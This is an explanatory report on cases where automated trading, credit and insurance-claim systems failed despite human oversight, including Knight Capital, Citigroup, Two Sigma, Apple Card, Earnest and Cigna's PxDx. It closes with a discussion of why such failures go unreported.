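The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports that the router made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and lost over $460 million.

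Knight's staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not display the limit, could not block orders and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

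Knight therefore had humans on the loop, but they had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the router. They naturally tried to diagnose the fault first, while the firm was losing $10 million a minute. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault. The SEC also concluded that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the failure. That check would also have been human review, but of a change to the system, made while nothing was trading and there was time to check carefully. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013).

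### A Citigroup trader passed 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022 a trader on a Citigroup desk in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. This created an order for 58 million units of an index priced at about $7,700 each, or $444 billion of shares.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes three points at which the trader could have noticed the error. First, the field the trader used to check the order's value should have shown $444 billion. Because a data feed was down, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Next, a window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. The warning about the basket's total size gave no figure, again because of the missing data. Finally,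 the trader clicked "OK" on a confirmation box that showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

Automatic controls did better, with blocks and suspensions stopping about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The trading algorithm also spread its sales over the day, which kept most of the remaining orders from reaching the market at once. Even so, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million. One European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

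Two teams were supposed to monitor such trades. Eight minutes before the mistake, one desk had handed its duties to another because of staff leave. The covering desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them, although it called the firm's trading desks to ask why the market was falling. The second team's software had filtered out all but eight of the alerts. That team emailed 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

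The trader who made the mistake was also the first to notice it, after seeing an unexpected position on a separate risk screen, and cancelled the order after several attempts. Better warnings would have helped, but perhaps not enough, since the trader had accepted a confirmation box that showed the correct figure. From 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had a limit, which traders could not override, on the total value of a basket. The London desk had none, and the FCA found that such a limit would have prevented the incident. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority imposed a separate penalty of £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

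### Who could change Two Sigma's models

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, uses computer models to help it invest. It knew of weaknesses in its controls over who could change the models but did not fix them. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that the firm would pay $90 million in civil penalties. The firm had already repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts.

Prosecutors later charged a former researcher, Jian Wu, with exploiting this access. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reports the allegation that Wu secretly altered models to make them appear more profitable than they were. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, puts Wu's alleged gain at $23.5 million and says prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive. The charges have therefore not been tested at trial.

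If the allegations are true, a person approving each trade would probably not have caught the problem, because the altered models' trades would have looked like any others. An interpretable model would have helped only if somebody had compared the version in use with the approved version. The obvious remedy is to restrict who can edit a model and require a second person to approve each change. As at Knight, a human check would have been more useful when somebody altered the system than when the system produced an output.

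### Apple Card and the missing explanation

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions with a statistical model, and customers could start using the card within minutes of applying. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap, and many people concluded that an opaque model was discriminating against women.

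The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination, or of unlawful discrimination through a neutral-looking policy.

The bank could also explain its decision about everyone who had complained to the regulator. Couples who shared their money often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage, but the bank had not told its customers this. The legal duty to give reasons for a refusal did not cover a low limit on a new card, and Apple Card customers had to wait six months before they could appeal.

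Having an officer approve each application would have been a poor remedy, because millions of people applied in the first few months and the investigation found no unlawful pattern for officers to correct. Customers needed someone who could see the reasons for a decision and reconsider it promptly. Within days of the complaints, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands' and dropped the six-month wait. This shows that faster appeals were possible all along, though not that the original limits were mistakes, because the bank was under intense public pressure.

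The investigation did not show that the card's credit decisions were fair in every sense. The New York State Department of Financial Services noted that lawful scores based on income and credit history can still reflect past discrimination. NerdWallet's *What the Latest Bad News for the Apple Card Means for Customers* reports that the CFPB later ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay a combined $89 million or more over customer service problems that had harmed cardholders.

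### Earnest's readable model and its underwriters

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to Massachusetts. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) presented the case as one about AI models. The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans as a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default. The scorecard counts as AI in the settlement because the definition covers any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions.

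Until September 2017, Earnest's scorecard included the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Anyone with access to the scorecard could have seen the variable, but not how it affected different groups.

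Earnest's underwriters could also override the model. Written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions, but until 2018 underwriters allegedly changed decisions and interest rates at their own discretion. An underwriter could, for example, offer a better rate to somebody who worked at a leading law firm. Earnest had no written policy on how to make these exceptions and did not routinely record them. Some applicants with similar finances received different outcomes. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce the earlier decisions. If so, the model could have repeated the underwriters' inconsistencies even after they lost this discretion.

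Staff also introduced errors into the refusal letters. They chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that at times left out some of the educational variables the models used. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce one. An employee then had to explain why the model had refused the application without knowing how it had reached that result.

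Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them. If they are accurate, the lender treated applicants unfairly despite having two features associated with caution, a readable model and human discretion. Full automation did not ensure fairness either, because until June 2023 a separate rule automatically refused anyone without at least a green card (US permanent residence) before any assessment of whether they could repay. Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models for unfair lending every year, keep records of its automated underwriting decisions for four years and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions.

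### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx in some of these reviews. For each test or procedure, the system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list that Cigna accepted. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for rejection. Former employees said that doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

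According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors for those two months.

Cigna designed PxDx to make it cheaper to reject claims for low-cost tests. Former executives told ProPublica that a normal rejection could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna used to pay such claims without review. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, it estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. In one company document, Cigna predicted that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx rejection.

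Nick van Terheyden was one of the few patients who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, even though the test had confirmed one. Cigna paid only after an independent reviewer overruled it, seven months after the test. Van Terheyden is a doctor, and most patients would find it harder to argue with an insurer for that long.

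Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It rejected the claim that its doctors did not examine cases, but declined to give details. In its court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

That word makes little difference to the choice of design. A list that matches procedures with diagnoses is about as interpretable as a system can be, and a doctor signed every rejection. If the reporting is right, the signatures met a legal requirement on paper but hardly affected the decisions. Reading a random sample of 1,000 files at five minutes each would have taken about 83 hours, less than the signing did. Cigna would have learned from the sample how often its list was wrong, though state laws would still have required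 individual review.

### The insurance lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) removed three of the six plaintiffs from the parts of the case that concern Cigna's PxDx system. A Cigna medical officer had testified in writing that these three plaintiffs' claims never went through PxDx. Patients receive a separate letter after a PxDx rejection, the officer said, and these three had none. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, and the judge accepted Cigna's account on the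 evidence so far.

The others could continue. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the judge allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because Cigna's own terms called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they and Cigna asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can cover other patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027. No court had yet decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

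A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, concerns a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and does not make coverage decisions. The two sides therefore disagree about whether nH Predict is a co-pilot system or, in practice, an autonomous one. They were still arguing in January and February 2026 over what evidence UnitedHealth had to hand over, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. That evidence could settle the question if it shows how often staff departed from the estimates.

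### What failed in each case

The table leaves out UnitedHealth, because the parties do not agree on the basic facts.

| Case | What people could do | What went wrong | What would probably have helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Watch positions and shut down the router | Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading | An automatic limit on total exposure |
| Citigroup | Read the warnings and cancel the order | The trader overrode the warnings and monitors missed the alerts | A limit on the whole basket that traders could not override |
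| Two Sigma | Change the models | A researcher allegedly altered them for personal gain | Restricted access and a second approval for changes |
| Apple Card | Answer complaints and review limits | Staff could not explain decisions, and appeals had to wait | Prompt appeals to staff who could see the reasons |
| Earnest | Override scores and choose refusal reasons | Inconsistent overrides, untested models and wrong reasons, as alleged | Tests of outcomes and records of overrides |
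| Cigna | Approve or refuse each rejection | Doctors signed without opening files, as alleged | Enough time to read the files |

Apple Card is the clearest case of a failure caused by too little human involvement, though the problem was in how appeals were handled rather than in the original decisions. Knight, Citigroup, Earnest and Cigna all had people who could have intervened. Two Sigma's problem was unrelated to whether a person approved the trades.

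These failures were partly due to poor human oversight, which is a reason to improve it rather than reduce it. The Citigroup trader did stop the sale, and a second technician might have prevented the failure at Knight. But good intentions and more reviewers would not have been enough, because reviewers also need time to think, the right information and the power to act. At Knight and Citigroup, trading was so fast that people had little time once the orders were live, and their screens and alerts did not make the danger clear. For those two firms, a fixed limit set by people in advance was the better safeguard.

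The cases offer even less support for the idea that interpretable models prevent failures, since Knight's router, Earnest's first scorecard and Cigna's list were all readable. Opacity did contribute to the failure at Earnest, when staff had to invent reasons for refusals they could not explain. At Apple Card, customer service agents could not explain the model's decisions, although the bank could.

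### Failures that nobody reports

These cases cannot show whether automated or human decisions fail more often, because the reasons they became public have little to do with how often such failures happen. For example, a lender whose faulty model wrongly refuses 10,000 people in a week may face an investigation and press coverage. Another lender whose 500 loan officers each wrongly refuse 20 people over a year harms just as many, but it will probably never learn that it has a problem.

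Successes are even harder to count. The limit that New York had and London lacked may have stopped many mistaken baskets since 2013, or it may have stopped none. Small failures also tend to stay private. In October 2011, ten months before its trading controls collapsed, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data, and it fixed only that system. This loss is public mainly because the SEC examined the firm's history after the much larger one.

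People who complain about credit decisions are not typical applicants. The Apple Card investigation began with a well-known entrepreneur's tweets, and most of those who complained to the regulator had good access to credit elsewhere. Applicants who are used to being refused credit may not think another refusal is worth reporting.

Regulators' accounts are also slanted, because an enforcement case is about the controls a firm lacked. Investigators look for a missing control and usually find one, but other firms may have had the same gap for years without a loss. Many of the facts come from settlements. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings about its conduct, and Earnest settled while denying the allegations, so no court tested either account.

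For these reasons, the record of failures is especially limited for AI agents, and none of the cases above involves one. The life insurer in the FSB's final report discovered in testing that its agents could be manipulated, but a fault caught in testing produces no enforcement order for others to study. Publication is also slow. The SEC's order on Knight came 14 months after the event, and the British notices on Citigroup took two years, so a detailed official account of an agent's mistake in 2026 might not appear until 2028.
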